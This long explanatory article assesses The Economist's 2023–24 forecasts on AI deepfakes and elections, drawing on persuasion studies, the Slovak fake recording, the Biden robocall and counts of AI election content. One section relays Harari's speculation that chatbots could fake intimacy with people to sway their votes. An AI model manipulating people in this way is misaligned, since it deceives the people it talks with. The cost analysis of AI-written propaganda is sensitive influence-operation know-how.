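# The Economist on AI deepfakes in the 2024 elections: its forecasts and how they turned out

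## What The Economist predicted, April 2023 to May 2024

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made with artificial intelligence (AI) that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. In 2023 many technologists and politicians expected deepfakes to disrupt the following year's elections. The Economist, a London weekly, mostly disagreed. It argued in August 2023 that AI would make false stories cheaper to produce but was unlikely to decide who won. The paper returned to the subject several times before the summer of 2024 and also published two outside writers who were more alarmed.

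Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, made it famous. Misinformation is any false or misleading information, whatever the intention, while disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shape opinion, often by a foreign state. None of these requires AI. A cheapfake, for instance, misleads by cropping, slowing or relabelling real footage.

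### Why 2024 looked dangerous

The new tools were cheap and easy to use. Kahn (2023), in *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech...*, described ElevenLabs software that could clone a voice from a sample a few seconds long, and image generators that anyone could use to make a photorealistic picture. Software that generated video from a written prompt could produce clips of only a few seconds, although a skilled forger could already make a fake video that would fool many people.

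By then, a deepfake had already appeared in Chicago's mayoral election. On 27 February 2023, the day before the vote, a Twitter account called Chicago Lakefront News posted a photograph of the candidate Paul Vallas with audio imitating his voice. The voice said that in his day a policeman could kill 17 or 18 people and nobody would "bat an eye". Vallas had never said this. His campaign complained, the clip was taken down and Twitter suspended the account, but thousands of people had already seen it, according to CBS News' *Vallas campaign condemns deepfake video posted to Twitter*. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought the audio was pretty well made. Vallas lost a run-off on 4 April. Kahn reported that the recording was not thought to have had much influence on the result, but he cited no measurement.

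Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, expected far worse. Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023) opens with his prediction of a campaign in which "you can't trust anything that you see or hear". He told CNBC that the elections would be "a mess" because social networks had not solved the problem of AI-made falsehoods and were cutting the teams that deal with them, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*.

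Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate panel in May 2023 that the use of AI to interfere with elections was a "significant area of concern", according to *OpenAI chief concerned about AI being used to compromise elections* (2023). In August he wrote online that he was nervous about future elections, and Futurism quoted him as citing personalised one-to-one persuasion backed by high-quality generated media. Campaigns had for years practised a crude form of this called microtargeting, which fits a political message to the traits of small groups or single voters. Altman was worried about how persuasive AI could be rather than the volume of material that Schmidt feared, so evidence against one fear is not automatically evidence against the other.

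Countries with some 4bn people, including America, Britain, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Taiwan, were preparing to vote in 2024.

The weight of a forecast in The Economist depends on the kind of article it appears in. A leader is an unsigned editorial that states the paper's own view. The Economist says its journalists debate leaders at weekly meetings open to all editorial staff, and it defends anonymity as a way for many writers to share one voice. A briefing is a long, unsigned report on a single subject, and some of the judgements in it are those of people interviewed for it. A guest essay is signed by an outside writer and does not commit the paper to the writer's views.

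### Harari's challenge

The earliest text was a guest essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which The Economist published on 28 April 2023 under the headline *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*. Harari argued that laws, money and religions are all stories people have agreed to believe, so a machine that commands language gains power over all of them. He asked readers to imagine the 2024 presidential race with tools that could mass-produce political content and fake news.

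Harari worried less about volume than about bots' ability to persuade people in conversation. People might soon spend hours arguing about abortion or the war in Ukraine with accounts they took to be human. They would be wasting their effort, since a bot has no opinion to change, while the bot could keep refining its messages until one worked. It could also make people fond of it, and Harari thought intimacy was the most efficient weapon in politics. He cited Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that the chatbot he worked on had become sentient. Harari asked what else chatbots might induce people to do if one could lead a man to risk a lucrative job.

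One engineer is weak evidence about how electorates will behave. Harari asked what will happen when AI systems compete to fake relationships with people and so convince them to "vote for particular politicians". Because he posed this as a question, it can't be judged right or wrong. He was more definite about remedies, calling for safety checks before any powerful AI tool reached the public, as with drugs, and a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI.

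### The argument of August 2023

The Economist gave its own answer on 31 August 2023 in a briefing, "AI will change American elections, but not in the obvious way", and a leader, *How worried should you be about AI disrupting elections?*, headlined "AI voted" in print. In a newsletter, it explicitly disagreed with Harari. It quoted his phrase about particular politicians and granted that AI would probably increase the amount of disinformation and make propaganda easier to personalise. It then referred readers to the leader for the reasons why democracy, an experiment some 2,500 years old, would survive.

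The argument rests on four premises. The most important is that voters are hard to persuade, especially on the political questions that matter most to them. Campaigns already try hard to persuade voters, yet they change behaviour only slightly. Political scientists call the strong version of this claim, that most campaign messages barely change how people vote, the minimal-effects hypothesis. The briefing cited academic studies in support. If professionals with large budgets achieve so little, someone making fakes with a chatbot is unlikely to do much better.

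Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had already told Kahn, however, that even marginal effects could be decisive in a close election. A tiny effect could not overturn a landslide, but it might tip a contest decided by a few thousand votes. So might many other things, which makes it hard to show afterwards that AI was the cause.

The Economist also argued that effort had not been what limited disinformation. Tools for making fake pictures and video had existed for years, and forgers who could already produce more lies than the public would look at had little to gain from producing them faster. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, made a similar argument in Kahn's article. He doubted that language models would make a noticeable difference, because people had already produced so much misinformation in recent presidential elections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive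 scientist at New York University, disagreed. He pointed to unprecedented volume and speed, and to how easily a propagandist could now write fluently in a foreign language.

Marcus was probably right that language had held some foreign operations back. Audio is a harder case for the paper, because a lack of skill had limited audio fakes and voice cloning removed that limit. Meserole himself made an exception for audio. He did not think video deepfakes would be good enough to play a big role before 2028, but he could easily imagine a scandalous audio clip, supposedly recorded at a private meeting, surfacing at a key moment. Those present would deny it, and nobody else could check.

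If the fakes did work, The Economist expected every side to use them, which would add more noise than advantage. It allowed that citizens might come to trust one another less, but thought it unclear that mistrust would systematically help one party. This is a good argument about who wins, but a poor one about the health of public debate, because some governments want the noise itself. Marcus had noted that a state such as Russia aims less to persuade its audience than to overwhelm it with lies. Kahn added that a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had named this tactic "the firehose of falsehood" and concluded that its purpose was to spread confusion and destroy trust.

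Last, The Economist expected the social networks and AI firms to respond, since they said they were working on the risks. It did not fully trust them to do so. It conceded that voluntary regulation has limits, and Schmidt had said only two months earlier that the relevant teams were shrinking. But its conclusion depends little on this premise, because a negligent platform does less damage if voters are as stubborn as the paper believed.

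Most of this reasoning is about voters and the market for lies, and little of it is about AI, so it did not depend on the fakes remaining crude. But it just partly answered Harari's better point, about a persuasive machine that befriends people. The only argument that applies to such a machine is that voters are hard to persuade, and The Economist inferred that from campaigns run by humans. It said only that personalised deepfakes were remote for the time being, a judgment about the technology of 2023 that would need to be reassessed with each new model.

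The leader concluded that panic was unwarranted. The podcaster Neville Hobson, summarising it for his listeners the following week, highlighted its closing prediction that America would see large-scale disinformation in 2024, but that it would come from Donald Trump.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told The Economist that there was still "not one convincing case of a deepfake making any difference whatsoever in politics". He was describing the past, not making a forecast. His remark still has some weight as evidence, because people had been making deepfakes for several years by then, but cheap, convincing voice clones were only months old.

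The briefing did accept that AI could influence voters indirectly. Social networks use ranking algorithms to decide which posts to show to whom, and these favour whatever appears popular. A network of bots can fake popularity by posting a story, then liking and sharing it until the algorithm shows it to real users. Partisan media notice that the story is spreading and pick it up. Most of its audience then gets it from an outlet they already trust, so the bots don't have to persuade voters directly. The premise about supply looks weaker here, because running a crowd of plausible fake accounts takes much less labour with a language model than by hand.

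On 8 September The Economist's podcast on American politics, *Checks and Balance* (2023), returned to the leader's question. Its guests included Chihhao Yu of the Taiwan Information Environment Research Centre, who discussed Chinese misinformation, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wanted AI regulated.

### From November 2023 to May 2024

In November 2023 *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2024* opened the new edition of The World Ahead, the paper's annual volume on the coming year, which Standage edits. He counted more than 70 elections in countries with around 4.2bn people. He noted worries about AI's effect on jobs and its use in election meddling, then wrote, "Its biggest actual impact? Faster coding." He thus expected AI to affect programming more than elections, though this doesn't rule out serious meddling. Standage also wrote that a few swing states, and perhaps only tens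 of thousands of people in them, might decide the American presidency, which is the situation in which Wachter's objection applies.

In January 2024 The Economist published a leader on fakes in general, *AI-generated content is raising the value of trust* (2024), which dropped some of the premises of its August argument. It said that fakes were getting harder to spot. It now held that forgers had the advantage over detectors, and that AI would probably end up producing fakes with no flaws that software could find. Regulated companies could be made to watermark their models' output (add a hidden mark of origin), but a fraudster running an open-source model at home would ignore the rule.

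The Economist still reached a calm conclusion, but for a new reason. It predicted that people would learn that a video is no better proof of an event than a drawing. They would check who had posted something before believing it, as people had done for most of history, and the fakes that lasted would mostly be the funny ones. But a public that has learned to doubt recordings will also doubt the true ones.

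In early 2024 Philip Fox, an analyst at the KIRA Center, a think-tank in Berlin, argued against the sceptics in a guest essay, *An AI-risk expert thinks governments should act to combat disinformation*. He began with a deepfake, released by a group of artists in November 2023, in which the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, appeared to announce a request to ban the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. One of his points was that politicians can easily dismiss real evidence as fake once fakes are common, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

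Fox conceded that the lips and voice in the Scholz video gave it away, that disinformation campaigns before generative AI had usually achieved little, and that text written by AI was at best slightly more convincing than text written by people. He thought AI changed only the quantity of writing and still images. Audio and video were different because nobody outside Hollywood had previously been able to make a realistic film of a public figure saying something he never said. Fox then used Nyhan's remark against the paper. A few weeks after the remark appeared, a fake recording of a party leader had spread in Slovakia two days before the national election, and Fox suggested that this might be the missing case.

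Fox wrote "might" and did not claim to know that the recording had moved votes. His main disagreement with the sceptics was over the burden of proof. They wanted evidence of harm before they worried, while he argued that AI was moving too fast for governments to wait for that evidence. He asked for watermarks and detection tools that worked, campaigns to teach people the tricks of disinformation in advance, and outside tests of what new models could do. Someone who accepts every premise of the August leader could still want all of these as a precaution.

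By May 2024 The Economist sounded more worried. On 8 May its science podcast, *Babbage* (2024), released an episode titled "Why disinformation is more dangerous than ever", with Standage among the contributors. The programme notes called disinformation "a growing threat to democracy" in a year when half the world was voting. That month's leader, *How disinformation works—and how to counter it* (2024), asked again how worried readers should be, using stranger and more concrete examples than those of the previous summer. In one, a Russian campaign accused Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, of a $1.1m shopping spree in New York. The story began as a YouTube video, passed through African fake-news websites and then spread through other sites and social-media accounts. This route resembles the roundabout one in the briefing, with bogus news sites in place of partisan ones.

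The paper did not change its view of who wins elections. So far, it wrote, there was "little evidence that disinformation alone can sway the outcome of an election". The qualifiers "so far" and "alone" made this more guarded than anything in its August 2023 case, but the conclusion was the same. The paper did change its account of the harm. It now said that many operations do not try to help a party at all and aim to pollute the public sphere, or to make people doubt that anyone can know the truth. In August 2023 it had treated noise mainly as a reason why no candidate would gain. It also asked for more from governments, and suggested that a European law obliging technology firms to share data with researchers could be a template for other countries. These changes were of substance as well as tone, but the podcast's title overstated them.

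### The predictions

None of the forecasts about AI and elections carries a probability. The paper was able to give one when it chose, for in the same letter that promised faster coding Standage put Trump's chance of regaining the presidency at one in three. Words such as "unlikely" and "for the time being" leave more room for escape. Nyhan's remark is not in the list below, since it is a source's judgement of the past, and neither are Harari's questions or Fox's warnings, which were never the paper's. Six claims remain that a reader could check against events:

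1. Some contests would see deepfake tricks. This comes from the briefing and is close to a safe bet after Chicago.
2. AI would be unlikely to win elections for particular candidates. This is the paper's own view and the centre of its reply to Harari; Nyhan's remark is a quoted source's support for it.
3. Voters would grow more mistrustful. The paper said this in its own voice too, though the leader put it as a risk more than a certainty.
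4. Campaigns' own use of AI would be mundane, a matter of office work more than trickery. This belongs to the briefing's reporting and was not part of the leader's case.
5. Personalised deepfakes, each made to suit a single voter, were remote for the time being. These are the leader's words, and they set no date.
6. The main source of disinformation in the American election would be Donald Trump and not ChatGPT. This is again the leader's own claim, and the boldest of the six.

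## The studies of persuasion behind the forecast

The Economist took its claim that voters are hard to persuade from academic research, which it summarised in the August 2023 briefing headlined *Mr Bot goes to Washington*. Only one of the studies concerned AI, and it modelled what AI-written propaganda would cost to produce. The others dealt with false stories and Russian posts in 2016, Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020, and ordinary American campaigning.

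### False stories and Russian posts in 2016

The Economist misdescribed the most striking number in its briefing, which is an estimate for fake news in general. It wrote that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott had studied "the Russian disinformation campaign" and estimated that it moved the candidates' vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. The figure comes from their 2017 paper, *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, for which they collected 156 false election stories from lists kept by Snopes, PolitiFact and BuzzFeed, regardless of who had written them. The producers they described included Macedonian teenagers who wanted advertising money and a Romanian who wanted to help Trump.

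Allcott and Gentzkow did not measure any change in votes either. They first estimated how many of the fake stories a typical American had read. Facebook users had shared the stories about 38m times, and at a generous 20 page visits per share that makes 760m visits, or about three per adult. A survey of 1,208 adults after the election gave a lower figure. About 15% of respondents recalled a typical fake headline, but 14% also recalled headlines that the researchers had invented for the survey. From this small gap, they estimated that the average adult had seen and remembered 1.14 of the stories.

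Allcott and Gentzkow then borrowed a measure of persuasive power from other researchers, who had found that one extra television advertisement changes vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a false story persuades as well as one advertisement, 1.14 stories would change vote shares by about 0.02 points and three stories by 0.06. The estimate depends on that assumption, and they acknowledged that a surprising story, such as the pope endorsing Trump, could move a voter more than an advertisement. They had also left out headlines that people saw without clicking. On the other hand, they had counted stories that readers did not believe, and many readers of pro-Trump stories already supported him. They took no position on whether fake news had decided the election.

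The pair also calculated that, to change the outcome, a single fake story would have had to win over about 0.7% of the Clinton voters and non-voters who saw it, making it as persuasive as 36 television advertisements, according to Chicago Booth's *Did Fake News Swing the Election for Trump?*. An ordinary hoax would probably not be that persuasive, but an extraordinary one might be.

The Economist also cited a study of Russia's own influence campaign, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts of every account they followed. Just 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the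 Russian campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. In the last month before the election, the average feed contained four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

The researchers then compared each person's preference in April with their vote in November. Their best estimate was that exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. They therefore detected no effect, but the interval does not rule out a small one. Eady and colleagues also stressed that their data were observational, so they could not establish cause. They knew which posts were in a user's feed but not which ones the user had read, and they did not examine images, video, other platforms or Russia's alleged hacking.

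The Economist reported this study fairly but left out the caveats. It was less careful about Facebook, writing that about 126m Americans had seen Russian posts. Eady and colleagues point out that Facebook's figure was for users who could have seen them. The error exaggerates Russia's reach, so it does not help The Economist's case.

### Experiments on feeds and campaigns

Experiments avoid the problem of cause by randomly assigning what people see. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allowed outside academics to run several on its users. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed the feeds of some of 23,377 people for three months around the election. Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 36.2% of the content in the changed feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers detected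 no change in eight measures of attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims.

The briefing said these users saw more items that challenged their beliefs. Content from the other side did increase, but only from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, and neutral sources gained more. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. The Economist concluded that the changes did not appear to alter anyone's outlook "at all". That is too strong, because the researchers calculated that a sample of about this size could reliably detect a change in vote choice only if it was at least 1.6 points, and many elections are closer than that. The lead author is Brendan Nyhan, whom The Economist also quoted on the harmlessness of deepfakes, so his remarks and this experiment are not independent evidence.

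In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave other users a chronological feed instead of the one Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm would have chosen. This experiment is more relevant to disinformation than The Economist noticed, because the new feed contained more dubious material. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by over two-thirds, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Polarisation and political knowledge still did not change significantly. But these users spent much less time on the platforms, so the total amount of dubious material they saw rose by less than its share. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal algorithm during the experiment, which altered what the control group saw.

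Meta could not block publication, but Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the project's independence, said the company had set the agenda in ways that limited that independence. Iyer reports that he also called the studies rigorous.

After the forecast, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) reported a more drastic experiment in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid them to leave the platform, then compared those who left for the six weeks before the vote with those who left for only one week. The effects on polarisation, turnout and the perceived legitimacy of the election were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have lost Trump some votes, but the result did not meet the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance, so it only weakly suggests that a platform as a whole might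 matter a little.

The evidence on campaigns is older and broader. In a typical field experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters will get a visit, a leaflet or an advertisement, and researchers later compare their choices with those of the other voters. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on whom Americans choose in general elections. Nine more experiments that they ran themselves also averaged zero, as Simon and Altay (2025) recount in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. This evidence is strong, and it is the best support for the minimal-effects hypothesis.

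This evidence has limits. Most voters in a general election can fall back on a party label, but they have no such guide in a primary, or in a contest like Chicago's mayoral election, where the ballot does not show the candidates' parties. A small average effect can also be real. Simon and Altay describe an eight-month advertising campaign, aimed at 2m persuadable voters, that was large enough to reveal small effects on turnout.

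Researchers later removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 vote. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects on turnout or on how people rated the candidates. But most of the presidential advertisements targeted the parties' own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the result is weak evidence about whether advertisements can change voters' minds.

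The Economist added its own argument that if clever technology could swing elections, the $14bn or so spent in 2020 would have handed victory to the candidates with more money. This is weaker evidence than the experiments. Rivals' spending partly cancels out, and donors send money to close races, so even a large effect of advertising might not show up when candidates' budgets are compared with their results.

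### What cheaper writing buys

The Economist took its figures on the cost of AI-written propaganda from *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023). It reported a saving of $3m, or two-thirds, on a campaign of 10m posts. This saving of 30 cents a post implies that each post costs about 45 cents without AI and 15 cents with it.

The original paper agrees. Musser, then at Georgetown University, used press reports on Russian propaganda outfits to put wages at between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and output at between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Across these ranges a human-written post costs 44 cents on average. In the AI version a language model drafts the posts and a person approves or rejects them:

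cost per usable post = (cost of checking a draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Musser assumed that workers can check drafts two to ten times as fast as they can write posts. Averaged over that range, checking costs about 9 cents a draft, and generating the text adds about 1 cent. If three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13 cents. The Economist's arithmetic is therefore sound, but it left out the uncertainty. Musser's 95% interval for the saving runs from $430,000 to $9.4m.

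AI firms can do little to push the price of propaganda back up by monitoring their customers. Musser estimated that if a freely downloadable model is 90% as reliable as the best commercial one, even perfect monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10m posts.

Musser's model covers only the writing. A propagandist must still build accounts, keep the platforms from deleting them and get people to share the posts, and he noted that maintaining the accounts often costs more than producing the content. The Twitter data suggest that writing was not Russia's main difficulty in 2016, because posts from most of its accounts reached almost no one in the sample. Eady and colleagues found that 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian material in users' feeds, and that most of the material arrived because ordinary people had retweeted it.

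Cutting the cost of a post from 44 cents to 13 cents does not make readers more likely to believe it, either. AI might still help indirectly. Musser expected it to remove the clumsy grammar and repeated text that expose foreign operations, which could keep their accounts running for longer. His $3m figure does not include that benefit, which may prove the more important one.

### When a small effect is enough

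A simple formula shows how reach and persuasion combine:

change in vote share ≈ share of voters exposed × effect on those exposed

The effect is the net percentage of exposed voters who switch to the candidate whom the message favours. Suppose, for illustration, that 3m people vote, 10% of them hear a fake recording and 1% of those switch. The favoured candidate's share rises by 10% × 1%, or 0.1 points, which is 3,000 votes. The gap between the candidates moves by 6,000, because each switcher takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. That would overturn a lead of 5,000 votes, but not a lead of two percentage points, or 60,000 votes. If the same 3,000 people stayed at home instead of switching, the gap would move by only 3,000 and the 5,000-vote lead would survive.

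Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect effects of 1.6 points or more, so they could have missed a one-point effect on those exposed. The research therefore does not refute Wachter's objection about close races. It is still consistent with The Economist's word "unlikely", since most elections are not that close.

The formula also applies to the Russian result. About 21% of American adults used Twitter in 2016. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, even a rise of 0.78 points among them, the top of the interval given by Eady and colleagues, would come to about 0.16 points across the country. The gap between the candidates would move by at most 0.33 points, less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

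AI most obviously makes it easier to send more posts to the same people, which does not increase the number of voters reached. It probably does little to persuade each voter more, because a tenth false story is unlikely to persuade as much as the first. To have a larger effect, AI would have to reach new voters or persuade voters better.

### From posts and advertisements to deepfakes

Simon and Altay argue that the old findings carry over to AI. Voters come to an election with loyalties often formed early in life, and any new message competes with many others. These obstacles are the same whether a person or an AI made the message. The argument is convincing for posts, articles and routine advertisements, because AI produces more of what researchers have already tested. Experiments on chatbots that argue back came later and are a separate matter.

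A realistic fake recording released on the eve of a vote is further from what these studies examined. In an advertisement, voters hear a claim from an interested party, whereas a recording seems to let them hear the candidate directly. Voters who believe it therefore have reason to change their minds more. Releasing it so late also leaves the candidate little chance to reply, though it gives the fake less time to spread.

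Averages are also a poor guide to such a case. The average effect across forty experiments can be zero even if one message in a thousand does real damage, and a forger who can make a thousand recordings needs only one to work. The Economist would answer with Nyhan's point that voters are learning to distrust recordings too. That may be true, but none of the studies the newspaper cited tested it.

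The feed experiments compare people who saw something with people who did not, so they also miss any effect that reaches both groups. Allcott and colleagues warn that changing a platform for many users at once could alter what news outlets cover, which their design cannot measure. The Economist's account of how AI might influence a campaign, in which bots push a story until partisan media pick it up, depends on that kind of effect.

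## What was found in the elections themselves

People looking for a deepfake that changed an election usually start with Slovakia, where a fake recording of a leading candidate spread two days before the parliamentary vote of 30 September 2023. It was audio, it came out late and the race looked close, so it met most of the conditions under which a small effect could matter. Philip Fox had suggested it as the convincing case that Brendan Nyhan could not find.

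### The Slovak recording

In the recording, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seems to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. They never had the conversation. The sound was poor, so the forger added subtitles and played the audio over a still picture of the pair.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the deepfake spread. Shortly after noon on 28 September, Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a hidden account, and it could not be traced further back. At about three o'clock Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put it on Facebook, and his posts drew about 50,000 views. The police issued a warning an hour later. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published a rebuttal shortly before ten that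 night, and Facebook marked the video as false the same day. One of the fact-checkers put the total at more than 100,000 views, plus 30,000 from a post on Instagram. A disinformation analyst quoted in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) thought hundreds of thousands of people had heard it.

Smer, the party of the pro-Russian populist Robert Fico, won by 23% to 18%, although exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. Slovak law bars the media from discussing the election in the last two days before the vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Several commentators concluded from this that a deepfake had swung a national election for the first time.

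The gap between the exit polls and the count is not evidence that the recording changed votes. Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so the answers would already include any votes it changed. The gap must have come from who agreed to answer. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point to distrustful Fico supporters who would not talk to pollsters, and the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia gave The Times the same explanation.

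Polls taken before the recording appeared make a better comparison. Smer led in four of the six that finished between 24 and 26 September, and its average lead across all six was 1.4 points, so its 5.0-point victory was bigger than expected. Yet Progressive Slovakia won 18.0% of the vote, almost the same as its average of 18.3% in those polls. Smer beat its own average by 3.3 points, while Republika, a far-right party, fell 2.7 points short. This looks more like a late move from Republika to Smer, or polls that had undercounted Fico's supporters all along, than voters deserting Šimečka over a scandal. But these are net figures, so some voters may have left Šimečka and been replaced by others.

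Smer's lead of about 148,000 votes also makes it harder to credit the recording with the result. If the recording produced that lead by switching voters from Šimečka to Fico, it would have had to switch 74,000 people. That is more than half of the 130,000 recorded views, even if every view was by a different voter. If 300,000 people heard it, about a quarter of them would have had to switch. No study of campaign persuasion has found an effect that large.

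A smaller effect could still have affected who governed. The Slovak National Party, which later joined Fico's coalition, cleared the 5% threshold for seats by only about 19,000 votes. But its result almost exactly matched the polls, so there is no sign of a late gain.

The recording may instead have persuaded people who already disliked Šimečka to vote, as the project leader of Demagog SK, a Slovak fact-checking group, suggested to The Times. That would fit Smer's late rise. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi goes further and asserts that the fake played a key role in rousing disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative because the data were lacking. Progressive Slovakia's own analysis found that the party had done better than Smer among undecided voters in the last days. The party is not a neutral source, but having lost, it had more reason to blame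 the fake than to excuse it.

De Nadal and Jančárik think the recording matters less than the public that heard it. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, and support for Ukraine was fading. Fico therefore had a receptive audience without any help from AI. But they do not treat deepfakes as harmless. They note that what circulates on Telegram is hard to measure, and that prominent politicians shared this fake as if it were real, which probably increased its reach more than the quality of the forgery did.

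### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters got a robocall in a clone of Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", according to *Combatting deepfakes* (2024). The message falsely implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November.

The call aimed to keep people at home. Most of the evidence that voters are hard to persuade concerns whom they choose, so it is less reassuring about a trick that misinforms them about how voting works. Biden still won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider the call's effect unclear. They write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that the trick works only on someone who believes the president has telephoned to ask them not to vote.

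They add that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that America already had rules against such calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined the man responsible $6m. This is a good argument against treating the call as a new kind of crime, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference, since a forger who hires an impersonator has to find a good one and trust him to keep quiet.

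### Counting the fakes

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made the broadest count of AI-enabled interference. It examined 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 and found examples in 19, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. The institute saw limited evidence that AI had caused any expected winner to lose.

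Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024) reported the count on 29 May, before Britain and America had voted. The figure of 19 was therefore provisional, and dividing it by 112 gives too low a rate. Simon and Altay report the institute's later, more informative counts of viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. It confirmed 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together. In the American presidential campaign it found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

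Samuel Stockwell, who worked on these counts, gave the institute's conclusion to a parliamentary committee in January 2025. He wrote in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He said this was because there was little AI-made material compared with the false statements of politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 had reached a similar audience.

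Kapoor and Narayanan instead examined what people had used AI for. They took all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's list of AI use in the 2024 elections, sorted them by whether anyone had meant to deceive, and found no such intent in 39. In those cases, candidates or their supporters had mostly used AI to improve campaign material, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed out his remarks and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI-made presenters to avoid reprisals from the government.

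For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated what the same deception would have cost with an actor, a video editor or someone skilled in Photoshop. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. One video on the list turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. This supports The Economist's argument that forgers had not lacked tools. The estimates are for single items, though, and a few hundred dollars each is a real obstacle to someone who wants to make a thousand items.

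Cheapfakes were also far more common. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the News Literacy Project, an American charity, found them seven times as often as AI-made fakes in its collection of falsehoods about the 2024 American election, and that the ratio in Bangladesh was more than 20 to one. In one cheapfake from India, a few cuts removed the "not" from the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's statement that Narendra Modi would not win.

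AI content that deceives nobody can still have an effect. In Indonesia the campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human-rights abuses who won the election, used AI to draw him as a lovable cartoon. A list of deceptions would leave the cartoon out, but it may have helped him more than any deepfake helped anyone else that year. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, correctly, that a campaign could have drawn the cartoon cheaply by hand.

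### What the lists leave out

A fake gets onto these lists only if somebody notices it and makes it public, so all of them would miss a good forgery shared in a private chat. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the WIRED list may be missing many entries. They point out that a separate list by the German Marshall Fund, an American think-tank, had only 133 entries. However, that list would miss the same private fakes.

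Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, avoided much of this problem by asking people to share their messages. They recruited 3,547 WhatsApp users in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. A program on each phone removed names and blurred faces before any data left the phone. The researchers collected 5.5m messages, including 2.1m images, from about 6,500 groups between March and July 2024.

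They then searched a random tenth of the images for AI-made ones. One AI model flagged possible ones, a second model checked them, and human experts reviewed the 3,158 that remained. This gave a rate of 0.7%. Because the first model missed some AI-made images, they tested it on images of known origin and raised the estimate to about 1.1% (95% interval: 0.9% to 1.8%).

Most of these images had nothing to do with the election. Two-thirds were social pleasantries such as greetings and devotional pictures, and nearly a quarter were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, which implies that about four in every 10,000 images overall were both AI-made and political. Misinformation was rare among the AI-made images, and they were less likely than other images to be forwarded many times on WhatsApp. Of the few partisan ones, 84% favoured the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, which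 was already the strongest party.

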